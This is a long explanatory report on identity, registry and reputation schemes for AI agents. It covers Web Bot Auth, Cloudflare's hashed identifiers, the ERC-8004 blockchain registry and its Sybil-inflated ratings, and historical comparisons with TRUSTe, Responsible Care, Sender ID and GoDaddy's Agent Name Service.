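The appeals court's reasoning gives AI companies a legal advantage if their agents work through the user's computer. These agents are also the hardest to identify with Web Bot Auth. A company that runs agents on its own servers can keep the private key there and sign every request, but an agent inside a user's browser sends its requests from the user's home, often through an account the user has already logged in to.

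The company could put its private key in the software, but then every user would have a copy and could misuse it. It could instead keep the key on its servers and sign each request remotely, but then it would normally learn which websites the agent visits. Giving each user a separate key protects the company's key but can make individual users easier to track.

Open-source agents may have no company behind them to sign their requests. OpenClaw, which lets people run a personal agent on their own computer, received 60,000 GitHub stars within three days of its launch in January 2026. DataDome reports that unsafe default settings exposed thousands of copies to the internet, and that attackers soon took over some of them. If the owners had given these agents signing keys, the attackers might have used the keys too, and websites would have traced the abuse to the owners.

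An owner can publish a key on a personal website, but that may amount to signing every request with their own name. The August draft by Meunier and Major prohibited keys tied to a particular person. The IETF version from September drops the prohibition and warns that such a key exposes personal information and allows tracking. People who run their own agents can therefore take part, but only by giving up some of the privacy of an ordinary browser. The draft suggests that agents not meant to identify themselves should not use the protocol.

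### One user behind a shared agent

Agents that run on a company's servers pose the opposite problem, because the website can identify the company but not the user. Suppose one person uses Muse to fill the hotel's calendar with false reservations. The hotel can either block Muse and turn away its honest users, or allow Muse and put up with the abuse.

In November 2026, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* argued that websites should be able to recognise the users behind agents and hold them accountable as if they had visited directly. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) summarises Cloudflare's complaint that when an order leads to a dispute or someone abuses a password, the website usually bears the cost, though it never saw the user.

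Cloudflare's answer is a hashed user identifier. A hash function turns information such as an account number into a code that is hard to convert back. The same account always produces the same code, so the hotel could block the person making false reservations without learning their name, while still accepting Muse's other users. Cloudflare made this control available to its customers the same week.

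This could be an improvement for honest users, because their agent would no longer be banned for someone else's abuse. A hotel could also recognise a returning guest. Cloudflare can argue that websites already recognise direct visitors through their accounts and browsers, so the code only restores the recognition that is lost when an agent visits for them.

A stable code also makes tracking easier, which is Flanagan's worry about agent identifiers in general. If the hotel, a clinic and a job website all receive the same code, they can combine their records without knowing whose they are. Once one of them learns the person's name, they can attach it to all the records. Hashing doesn't prevent this, and it may not even hide the original information. Unless the calculation includes a secret, anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for a match.

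A pairwise identifier is different for each website. It would prevent the hotel's and the clinic's records from being linked and still let the hotel block an abusive guest, but hotels couldn't use it to warn each other. Cloudflare is also working with Mozilla, Google and Microsoft on PACT. *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a protocol for verifying legitimate traffic without tracking users.

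How long a code lasts also matters. If users can reset it at any time, the person making false reservations can return the next day as a new customer, but a permanent code lets the hotel build up a record of an honest guest over many years, including stays the guest might have preferred to book under a fresh account. Cloudflare intends to bring its ideas to standards bodies through a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation, but it had not named the other members when it announced the plan.

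## What fills a registry that anyone can join?

Someone who runs a single agent at home may not qualify for Cloudflare's recognition, but can register the agent on a public blockchain without permission. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company can refuse or delete an entry. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries of this kind, went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. By mid-May it had more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains, but only about 7% had a valid agent description that listed at least one service.

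### How ERC-8004 works

Registering an agent creates a numbered token in the owner's wallet, which is an account on the blockchain. The token can link to a registration file stored elsewhere. This file contains the agent's name, a description of what it does and its service endpoints, which are the addresses where other software can reach it. The owner pays the blockchain's transaction fee, and nobody checks who the owner is or whether the agent exists.

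A separate reputation registry stores feedback. Any wallet can score an agent, except those of its owner and authorised operators. The standard also describes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had launched one on the main networks by May.

If an unfamiliar travel agent's software contacted the hotel, the hotel could look up the software's number, read its file and see what others had said about it. This is useful only if the file describes a real agent and the reviewers are real customers.

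### What people registered

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch to 13 May 2026. They then tried to download each agent's file and checked whether it followed the standard.

| Blockchain | Registrations | No link to a file | Valid file that lists a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 53% | 3% |
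| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 9% | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 37% | 15% |

Weighted by the number of registrations, the last column averages about 7%, or some 12,000 agents. This may be too high, because the researchers counted endpoints that a file declared, whether or not anything answered there, though the paper's abstract calls them "live".

On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created almost half of the registrations. On BNB Smart Chain, most files were valid, but people had copied them from templates. The same description of an AI trading agent appeared for 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain.

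Owners can have honest reasons for leaving an entry empty. They may want to reserve an identity before the agent is ready, much as people register domain names they don't yet use. Some companies also register identities in bulk for their customers. One account linked to a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them on to different wallets. But few owners came back to finish an empty entry. Of those on Ethereum who later added a link, 92% did so within a day.

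Launch-day registrations were even emptier. In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, Liu (2026) examined the first 10,000 agents, which 394 wallets registered in less than eight hours. Only 2,144 of the agents had a link, and only 72 of those links led to a readable file.

### Two ways to inflate a registry

The updated version of *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains up to 1 September 2026. On BNB Smart Chain, 264,877 wallets registered an average of about 1.2 agents each, while on Avalanche, 54 wallets registered an average of 33.5 each. The BNB Smart Chain pattern is consistent with people creating many wallets in the hope of collecting free tokens, which blockchain projects sometimes give to early users.

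A limit on registrations per wallet would stop the bulk registrations on Avalanche, but not someone who uses a new wallet each time. Shen and colleagues add that registration fees wouldn't stop bulk registration. That seems doubtful, because a fee for each entry would make 33 entries cost 33 times as much as one. A small fee may not be enough, though. Ethereum is by far the most expensive of the 16 blockchains to register on, yet it had 50,657 registrations, an average of 4.5 per wallet.

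Researchers don't agree on the total number of registrations. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a public index on 3 August and counted 386,665 registrations on 26 blockchains. It counted 40,591 on Base, about 10,000 fewer than Xiong and colleagues had found there in May. The count depends on the source as well as on what people choose to register, even though enrolment is supposed to be the easiest level of success to measure.

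### A reputation for less than a cent

Feedback could help the hotel tell real agents from empty entries, but one person can also write feedback from many wallets. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers many identities that vouch for one another. Anyone who checks the agent's record sees what appear to be many satisfied customers. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party creates identities that look independent.

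ERC-8004 can report an agent's average score. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a new rating v moves the average to a target τ when

v = (n + 1)τ − nm.

Suppose HotelBot has four ratings that average 80, and its owner wants 90. The owner can submit one rating of 130 from a second wallet, because the registry accepts almost any number. The same method can destroy a reputation. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

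If the hotel ignored scores above 100, the owner would need k ratings of 100, where

k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ), rounded up.

HotelBot would need four ratings to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues found that the median rated agent needed only one. The median fee for submitting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base, so HotelBot's four ratings would cost about a cent on Base.

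The standard's designers knew that a plain average was easy to manipulate. They expected users to choose which reviewers to count, and other services to develop better scores. But this depends on ratings of the reviewers themselves, which had not yet emerged. Scores were also hard to compare, because some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5, others used 0 to 100, and some entered an agent's revenue in dollars.

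To find out how much feedback came from coordinated wallets, the researchers traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first money. They flagged reviewers whose wallets were first funded by the same source and removed their feedback.

| Blockchain | Reviewers | Share flagged | Rated agents | Agents that keep any feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 1,559 | 1,312 (84.2%) |
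| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 4,310 | 954 (22.1%) |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 28,592 | 3,770 (13.2%) |

In total, about 6,000 agents, or 3.5% of all those registered, have any feedback left. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the original feedback came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task.

Shared funding doesn't prove manipulation, since a company that sets up wallets for its customers could produce the same pattern. But some of the groups are hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and all but one then became inactive. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 connected reviewers wrote about three-quarters of all the feedback.

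The flagged feedback didn't always raise agents' scores. On Ethereum, removing it lowered the median score by 11 points among agents that had both flagged and unflagged feedback, but on BNB Smart Chain, removing it raised the median by 9. Much of the activity on Base looks like automated rating of everything in the registry, including agents with no file.

Xiong and colleagues didn't establish that anyone lost money because of a false score. On Base, the median agent with identifiable payments had received about $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of a rating but too little to attract a serious fraudster. Manipulation would become more tempting if agents began to handle hotel bookings worth hundreds of euros.

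Registrations are transferable tokens, and Shen and colleagues point out that an agent's feedback moves with its token. A fraudster may therefore be able to buy an honest agent's reputation instead of faking one.

### Who wants a seal of approval?

Most ERC-8004 entries are empty, which makes the registry uninformative but not necessarily misleading. Older voluntary schemes show that certification can mislead when it tends to attract those who most need to look trustworthy, a problem called adverse selection. Nobody has yet compared the honesty of registered and unregistered agents.

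The best-known example is TRUSTe's privacy seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared TRUSTe's members with about half a million of the most visited websites. The paper's independent measure of trustworthiness was a set of tests by SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board included Edelman. SiteAdvisor entered a fresh email address in each website's forms to see how much junk mail followed. It also installed the programs that websites offered and scanned for spyware.

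| Websites | Number tested | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a website is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

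TRUSTe's members failed more tests, and the difference remained statistically significant when Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads. He restricted the comparison this way because members might have failed more tests only because they ran more complex websites. The journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), reports the same result.

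In a blog post, TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified website had to change something before it was certified. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because TRUSTe's rules mostly concerned privacy policies. They set no limit on how many emails a member could send or what its software could do. One member's sign-up form led to 485 emails a week. The seal was misleading because visitors took it as a sign of general honesty, which TRUSTe hadn't checked.

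TRUSTe also had little reason to be strict, since its income came from the websites it certified. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and didn't require a member to change anything in response to any of them. The quality of its members seems to have fallen. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. Later members could take advantage of the good reputation that early members such as Microsoft had given the seal.

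BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, requiring them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles consumer complaints, and to have a satisfactory record there. Its members were less likely than average to be untrustworthy, but with only three untrustworthy sites among them, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

BBBOnLine's stricter seal, for privacy, also stayed small. BBBOnLine issued only 631 privacy certificates before it closed the programme to new applicants. Its reliability seal involved less scrutiny and had about 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy than privacy seal holders.

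### A code of conduct without penalties

A voluntary scheme can also fail if members stop making an effort after they join, which economists call moral hazard. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, looked for both problems in Responsible Care, a programme that the main American chemical trade association created in 1989. Public trust in the industry had collapsed during the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

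All members of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

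King and Lenox used the US government's records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, which covered 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from a facility of its size in the same part of the industry, so that a large plant wouldn't count as badly run just because it was large.

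Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join, as adverse selection would predict. But large companies and those with well-known names were also more likely to join, and they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Many probably joined to protect that reputation rather than to hide their own record. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirtier companies rushed to join after the first year.

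King and Lenox found no evidence that, after joining, members reduced their emissions faster than other companies did. The programme's supporters had hoped that shared expertise and embarrassment in front of other chief executives would be enough. But the study covers only emissions, so it would miss other benefits, such as better preparation for accidents.

The industry later replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists impartial evaluation and outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, among the features of effective programmes.

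### What makes a club worth joining

Some political scientists analyse voluntary programmes as clubs, which in economics provide something that members can share but others can't use. For a voluntary programme, this is usually a good reputation. Prakash (2000), in *Responsible Care*, applied this idea to the chemical industry and later developed it with Matthew Potoski.

A successful club needs a meaningful entry standard, monitoring to make sure members keep to it, and a benefit that only members receive. Without that benefit, honest companies have no reason to pay the cost of joining. Responsible Care had weak monitoring. It also offered only a weak members-only benefit, because a better image for the chemical industry would also help companies that stayed out. Nash, who studied the codes of several trade associations, notes that companies can enjoy many of an association's benefits without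 joining.

If a club offers a valuable benefit but has a weak entry standard, it attracts impostors. Suppose a hotel gave every agent in the ERC-8004 registry a 10% discount. Registrations would soar, but mostly because people would register whatever software they already used. The hotel could reserve the discount for operators that had passed an inspection, but then it would need someone to inspect them.

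### What entry costs and what it proves

Suppose 1,000 honest operators and 100 dishonest ones run AI travel agents. A hotel that knows nothing else about an operator assumes a 91% chance that the operator is honest. A free registry attracts 900 of the honest operators and all the dishonest ones. Only 90% of registered operators are then honest, so looking one up tells the hotel almost nothing.

Now suppose the registry inspects applicants and admits only 300 honest operators and five dishonest ones. Then 98% of registered operators are honest. But if the hotel accepts only them, it turns away 700 other honest operators. These numbers are invented, but the two BBBOnLine seals show a similar trade-off.

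A fee doesn't necessarily keep dishonest applicants out of a registry. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and still attracted more than its share of bad websites, probably because a seal was worth at least as much to them as to honest ones. A fee works better against Sybil registration, because someone who wants 80 identities has to pay it 80 times.

A deposit can discourage dishonest operators more than honest ones, because the honest ones get their money back. If a fraudster expects to gain $50 and has a 20% chance of being caught, the deposit must exceed $250 to make the fraud unprofitable. Someone still has to decide who cheated, and a person who runs one agent as a hobby may not have $250 to spare.

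Inspection can directly test what the hotel wants to know, but it is slow and expensive, and inspectors paid by applicants have an incentive to be lenient. Software can check who controls a domain, as it does for website certificates, but no comparable test exists for whether an agent's operator will treat customers fairly.

### The case for leaving the door open

An open registry has advantages. Nobody can keep out a competitor, a hobbyist or an operator from an unpopular country. Developers can try things that a committee might not approve, and they can write software that uses the entries without negotiating with a company. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the standard's flexibility makes it easy to adopt.

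Strict rules would also have been hard to write in January 2026, when hardly anyone knew what agents would use the registry for. Designers can now fix problems that showed up in the early data, such as reviewers using different scales. The registry is less than a year old, which is too young to count as a failure under Thaler and Aboba's five-year rule.

However, most of these advantages are about finding an agent, not trusting it. A telephone directory is useful even if it lists dishonest businesses, as long as nobody mistakes a listing for a recommendation. ERC-8004 makes that mistake more likely by putting scores next to its listings.

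### Repairing the registry

Xiong and colleagues propose six changes to the standard, which they also sent to its designers:

- A common test should establish whether an agent is active, so that search tools can hide empty entries.
- Each type of score should have a fixed unit and range.
- The registry should replace the plain average with a median or similar measure and limit each reviewer's influence.
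- Feedback should refer to a payment or task that others can verify.
- Influencing a score should cost more when more money depends on it, for example by requiring reviewers to risk a deposit.
- The registry should count connected wallets as one reviewer by default.

Hiding empty entries, as proposed, would be easy and would remove much of the clutter, although someone could still generate thousands of files that pass the test. Using the median rating would stop one extreme rating from ruining an agent's score, but the median fails once more than half of the ratings are false. On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6% of the feedback, so a median would help little unless the registry also dealt with connected wallets.

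Proof of payment is harder to fake than a score, but an agent's owner can pay the agent from another wallet and get the money back. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in x402, a payment system for agents. On one day in December 2025, users of one version of x402 moved $103,687. At least 42% of that total was money counted again each time a recipient passed it on.

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, try to solve this by making a seller's rating depend on which buyer is asking. Their system looks for chains of past payments between the buyer's trusted contacts and the seller. Payments among a fraudster's own wallets don't help unless money also flows from someone the buyer trusts. The researchers tested the method on 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million, and simulated attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers would see. Manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what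 those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method that compares buyers' habits. But the average payment was about nine cents, so 20% of a typical buyer's spending may still be a small sum. An honest new seller would also struggle to get a rating because it has no payment history.

*AgentValve* (2026) limits the damage instead of trying to score agents reliably. Honest agents decide how much risk to accept from the agents they deal with, and creating more fake identities doesn't raise that limit. If the hotel's contacts trusted a group of agents with no more than €50 in total, a fraudster in that group could create a thousand more agents and still put no more than €50 at risk. This would suit small automated purchases better than a first booking worth €280.

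*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends linking every agent to a human principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. That would deal with Sybil registration most directly, but someone would have to verify each person's identity, and the registry would no longer be open to everyone on equal terms. Shen and colleagues suggest that deposits, proof of personhood and similar safeguards could be added to the existing registry. Anyone could still list an agent, but the hotel could ignore the scores and deal only with agents that also had a credential from an issuer it trusted.

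## Does it matter whether the standard is open or proprietary?

If the hotel accepts only agents with a credential from an issuer it trusts, it still has to choose a system for checking those credentials. Microsoft sells one for use inside companies, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, hosts several that anyone may use. Supporters of open standards argue that companies won't build on a system a competitor owns. Something similar happened in 2004, when free-software projects refused to adopt an email authentication method because of Microsoft's patent licence. But that method had other problems too, and even an open standard can let one company decide which agents get in.

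### Four things that can be open or closed

A scheme can be open in one respect and closed in another, so it helps to look at four parts separately:

- The specification is the document that explains how the scheme works. It is open if anyone can read and follow it.
- Patents can restrict who may use the methods in that document. The IETF allows patented methods in its standards, although participants have to disclose the patents they know about.
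- The software puts the specification into practice. It is open source if anyone may use, change and redistribute it.
- The registry or list determines which agents or issuers relying parties accept.

An open specification often depends on a list of trusted issuers that isn't open to everyone. Anyone can read the specification for website certificates and create a certificate with free software, but browser makers still decide, through their root lists, whose certificates their browsers trust.

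Publishing a specification doesn't determine who controls admission. Any operator can sign its agent's requests with Web Bot Auth, but Cloudflare decides which operators to recognise on its network. Anyone can register an agent under ERC-8004, and a listing there proves very little.

### Sender ID and Microsoft's patents

In 2004 an IETF working group, MARID, tried to agree on how domain owners could list the servers allowed to send their mail. The main proposal, Sender ID, combined SPF with a Microsoft method for deciding which of a message's sender addresses to check, and Microsoft had applied for patents.

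In a patent disclosure to the IETF, Microsoft promised everyone a royalty-free licence on non-discriminatory terms. The problem was that each software developer had to contact Microsoft, then sign and return an agreement, according to Cover Pages (2004), a website about technical standards. In eWeek's *Sender ID Wars Heat Up*, Larry Rosen, a lawyer for the Open Source Initiative, explained that open-source licences let anyone who receives a program change it and pass it on with the same rights.

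Suppose a volunteer signs Microsoft's agreement and adds Sender ID to a free mail server. A hosting company then changes a few lines of code and gives the modified server to its customers. The mail server's licence allows this, but the volunteer can't pass on Microsoft's patent rights, so the hosting company would need its own agreement with Microsoft.

In an open letter of 2 September, the Apache Software Foundation, which publishes a widely used spam filter and a mail server, refused to use Sender ID on these terms (Apache Software Foundation, *DEPLOY*, 2004). Two days later Debian, which assembles free programs into an operating system, called the licence incompatible with its free-software guidelines (Debian, *DEPLOY*, 2004). Both letters arrived during the working group's final comment period, which ended on 10 September (Newton, *IETF MARID WG Co-Chair Judgment of Consensus on Last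 Call*, 2004). The IETF closed the group later that month, before it had produced a standard.

Such refusals can affect people who don't use free software at all. In the earlier example with lost contact, adoption had to pass 61% before the next user gained by joining. If programs that couldn't accept the licence ran 40% of mail servers, adoption would stop at 60%, just short of that threshold. The 40% is hypothetical, but free software did run a large share of mail servers at the time.

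### How much did the licence explain?

Hardie, the IETF official responsible for the group, gave other reasons for closing it. In the closing message, Hardie (2004) wrote that the effort would be better spent on "gathering deployment experience", and later added on an IETF mailing list that the group was very unlikely to agree because it "kept re-spinning old arguments" about the design.

Some members insisted that any check include the address the user sees. Others disagreed, or wanted to check the envelope address so that a server could decide what to do with a message before accepting it. DMARC later solved the problem by comparing the domains in the two addresses.

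eWeek's *Internet Task Force Shuts Down Anti-Spam Working Group* describes further disputes. Supporters of similar methods kept arguing for their own, and another company had a trademark claim on the name "Sender ID". Still, not everyone thought the group was beyond saving. One participant believed that a rough consensus was within reach and blamed the group's leaders for not settling the patent question months earlier.

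Later events suggest that the licence was only part of the problem. In 2006 Microsoft promised not to enforce its patents against anyone who used Sender ID, yet few domains adopted it. But by then many domains had published SPF records and had little reason to switch, so the licence may still have discouraged adoption in 2004.

DKIM also involved a patent, because it grew partly out of DomainKeys, a method Yahoo had patented. Yahoo let developers choose between its own licence and the GNU General Public License, a common free-software licence, and the IETF published DKIM as a proposed standard in 2007. Yahoo's terms probably helped. But DKIM also had a technical advantage over Sender ID, because its signature can survive forwarding, so we can't isolate the effect of the licence by comparing the two.

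Thaler and Aboba concluded from the eight protocols they studied that open specifications and code matter most when competing proposals are about equally useful and equally easy to deploy. If they are right, openness won't make an agent identity scheme succeed when operators have no reason to join, but it may decide which of several similar schemes survives.

### Who runs today's schemes

Most current schemes for finding or identifying agents have published specifications. They differ more in who runs them than in whether their specifications are public. Few have reliable figures on use.

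| Scheme | What it does | Who runs it | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service (ANS) | Names and verifies agents through their operators' domains | A Linux Foundation project in which GoDaddy has three of five committee seats | "Thousands" of outside agents in April 2026, according to GoDaddy |
| Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) | Lets AI systems search for agents and tools | Authors at companies including Google and Hugging Face | No public count |
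| KYA-OS | Shows whom an agent acts for and what that person allowed | A task force at the Decentralized Identity Foundation | Demonstrations only |
| MCP Registry | Lists servers that offer tools to AI systems | The MCP project, under the Agentic AI Foundation | About 78,000 listings, a third with measured downloads |
| AGNTCY | Provides a directory, identities and messaging for agents | A Linux Foundation project that Cisco began | More than 75 supporting companies, but no public count of agents |
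| NANDA | Keeps a small index that points to signed descriptions of agents | A research project that began at MIT | No reliable count |
| Entra Agent ID | Gives agents accounts in a company's own directory | Microsoft | No independent count |

The MCP Registry has the most detailed figures, although it lists tools for agents, not agents. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, connects AI systems to those tools. Anthropic created it and later passed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026) found download counts for 24,806 of the 78,140 servers listed on 5 December. These totalled 99 million over 30 days, and ten servers accounted for 65% of them. Nobody can measure downloads in the same way for the other listings, so those servers may be busy or abandoned. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use, because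 downloaded software may never run.

Membership figures are even harder to interpret. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) passed 300 members in October. AGNTCY had more than 75 supporting companies when it moved to the Linux Foundation, according to APMdigest's *Linux Foundation Welcomes the AGNTCY Project*. A company can join such a group to influence the standard, watch competitors or gain publicity without giving any agent an identity.

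Unlike a domain name, KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) lets a shop check which agent is buying, who the human customer is and whether that customer gave permission. The identity company Vouched donated it in March 2026, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*. Companies can reach the first of its three conformance levels with login technology they already have, but the ability to revoke a credential starts at the second. The low entry requirement makes it easier to join, but future adoption figures will need to separate the levels. Otherwise they could mislead, as DMARC figures can when they include domains with a policy of "none".

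ARD is mainly for finding agents and tools. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) proposes that businesses describe their agents on their own domains and that search services index the descriptions, much as search engines index web pages. An AI system could then look for a booking tool when it needs one, even if nobody had installed it. The August version was still a proposal.

### GoDaddy and the Agent Name Service

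ANS ties each agent to its operator's domain and gives every version of the agent its own name, such as ans://v1.4.2.travel.example.com. Rudra (2026) explains in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* that operators first prove they control the domain, then receive certificates for the agent, and a public log records the registration. The hotel can check that the registration exists, that nobody has revoked it and that the visiting agent holds the right key. If version 1.4.2 keeps booking the wrong dates, the hotel could block that version and accept the next one.

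Courtney, Narajala and colleagues' *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (2026), a draft whose lead author works at GoDaddy, is a public specification, but operators still need someone to register them. A registration authority checks the operator's domain and issues two certificates. One comes from a private certificate authority, which browsers don't trust by default, so a website that checks it needs its own list of authorities to accept. If most websites accepted only GoDaddy's authority, an operator could read the specification, run the free software and still need GoDaddy's approval.

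In December 2025, GoDaddy (2025) described ANS as its own naming system and opened a marketplace for verified agents on its website. In 2026 the Linux Foundation promised a standard that wouldn't rely on "proprietary registries or centralized control", according to Biometric Update's *Linux Foundation unveils DNS-based identity standard for AI agents*. ANS became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November, with support from eleven organisations, including Cloudflare, Salesforce and the certificate authority DigiCert.

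GoDaddy kept three of the five seats on the committee that runs the project, enough to outvote the other two members, although the project's charter calls for open meetings and decisions that everyone can see. The committee must hold an election within 12 months, and after that no company may hold half or more of the seats.

The charter also requires new code to use the Apache 2.0 licence, whereas the project's existing libraries use the MIT licence. Anyone who contributes code under Apache 2.0 licenses any patents of their own that the contribution would infringe. The MIT licence contains no explicit patent licence. The new rule makes a patent dispute like the one over Sender ID less likely, but it doesn't bind a patent holder who never contributes.

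GoDaddy's figure of "thousands" comes from The Domains' *GoDaddy Q1 2026 earnings report* (2026). It measures enrolment only, not how many websites check ANS names. GoDaddy had 20.4 million customers at the time, so it could enrol many more agents by making registration automatic. But its record with DNSSEC is not encouraging, because it charged extra for signing and hardly any customers paid.

### The case for a single supplier

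Many companies already use Microsoft Entra to manage their employees' accounts. Entra Agent ID adds accounts for agents, so an administrator can see which agents exist, limit what each can reach and switch one off. The product uses OAuth, an open standard for access tokens, but Microsoft controls the software and the service.

A proprietary system like this has practical advantages. A company that uses Entra can give its agents accounts without waiting for other companies to do the same, so it avoids the tipping-point problem. Microsoft can settle a design question by itself, while MARID's members argued until the IETF closed the group. Customers also know whom to contact when something breaks.

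Demand inside companies seems strong. *Reflections on AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe 2026* (Caballero, 2026) describes a conference where most main-stage talks were sponsored and many were about building agent platforms for large companies. Caballero, who works for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, also noticed a tension between these companies' huge deployments and the general feeling that "we're so early". A company that needs to control its agents now may not want to wait for a standard.

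The main disadvantage of a proprietary standard is dependence on the supplier. If Microsoft raised its prices or dropped the product, customers would have to move every agent's account elsewhere. Under an open standard, they could buy the same service from a competitor. When AGNTCY joined the Linux Foundation, Roger Barga of Oracle said that discovery and identity should work across all of a company's technology, "not just specific vendor ecosystems". Oracle competes with Microsoft, so it also has a commercial reason to say this. Open standards can also come with paid support. Red Hat, another of AGNTCY's backers, built its business on supporting free software.

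Several suppliers are useful only if websites accept credentials from all of them. If the hotel's list contains a single issuer, an operator can't avoid that issuer by choosing different software.

A proprietary system is a reasonable choice for agents that stay inside one company, because nobody else has to adopt it. It works less well for the hotel, which needs to identify agents from companies it has never dealt with. If those companies and the hotel all had to accept one supplier's terms, each one that refused would make the scheme less useful to the rest, as happened with Sender ID.

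### Is the field converging?

Rival standards can prevent each other from spreading. In the earlier example with only the basic cost, adoption had to pass 9% before it grew by itself. If 12% of users adopted an identity standard but split evenly between two incompatible ones, each would have 6% and both would stall. Software that accepts either standard would solve this by combining the two groups.

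Some of the current schemes are starting to connect in this way. ANS publishes its records in a format from DNS-AID, a project for finding agents through the domain name system. The network company Infoblox started DNS-AID, and the Linux Foundation (2026) now hosts it. AGNTCY's directory can verify ANS identities, and a search tool for ANS has passed ARD's tests. These links show that the designs can work together, but not that anyone relies on the combination.

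*Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026), which the Decentralized Identity Foundation presented on its blog on 1 December, is the best recent comparison. It compares the protocols' software downloads, development activity and popularity on GitHub as of 19 November. Developers had largely settled on MCP for connecting agents to tools and on A2A, which Google started, for communication between agents. There were many competing approaches to identity and delegation, meaning proof of whom an agent acts for and what it may do, but no clear winner. The protocols announced most heavily were often not the ones developers used.

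Edwards runs two companies that sell identity technology, so an unsettled market suits him. But he also reports that Web Bot Auth leads the identity schemes in downloads, and this finding is more credible because Web Bot Auth doesn't use the decentralised identifiers and credentials that he and the foundation promote. The finding also fits the history of WEP and SSH, which spread because organisations could switch them on without waiting for everyone else. Unlike KYA-OS, Web Bot Auth identifies only the source of a request, not the customer behind it.

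Sources agree less on whether the large number of projects is a problem. *AI Protocols* (2025), a draft submitted to the IETF, noted that MCP, A2A and AGNTCY partly overlapped. Branscombe (2026), a technology journalist, had only just worked out how MCP and A2A fitted together when ARD appeared. Branscombe's article, *The protocol proliferation problem*, attributes the number of protocols partly to experimentation, after which some will die off, and partly to large software companies' obvious interest in defining how agent registries work.

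Flanagan is less worried. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026), she found less duplication than expected between the IETF and the W3C, which sets standards for web pages. Even within the IETF, two groups that appear to overlap have different jobs. One is working on how publishers can state whether AI systems may use their content. The other is developing Web Bot Auth, a way to identify the software that fetches that content.

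At the IETF's November meeting, IETF 127, several groups were still discussing how to identify agents. If their purposes differ as much as Flanagan argues, separate standards aren't necessarily wasteful, though it would be wasteful to have two incompatible ways of proving the same customer's permission.

ANS, DNS-AID, ARD and Web Bot Auth all start from the operator's domain name, so a hotel that begins checking domain-based signatures now is unlikely to waste the effort, whichever scheme succeeds. It has more reason to wait before choosing a way to verify what its customers have authorised.

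## Who gains power when an identity scheme succeeds?

Domain-based schemes tie an agent's identity to a name that its operator rents by the year. If the name ends in .com, part of the rent goes to Verisign. Domain Name Wire (2026) reports that Verisign's operating margin in 2025 was 68%, among the highest of any large American company. Verisign can earn this much partly because .com succeeded, and a successful registry of AI agents could give its owner the same kind of power.

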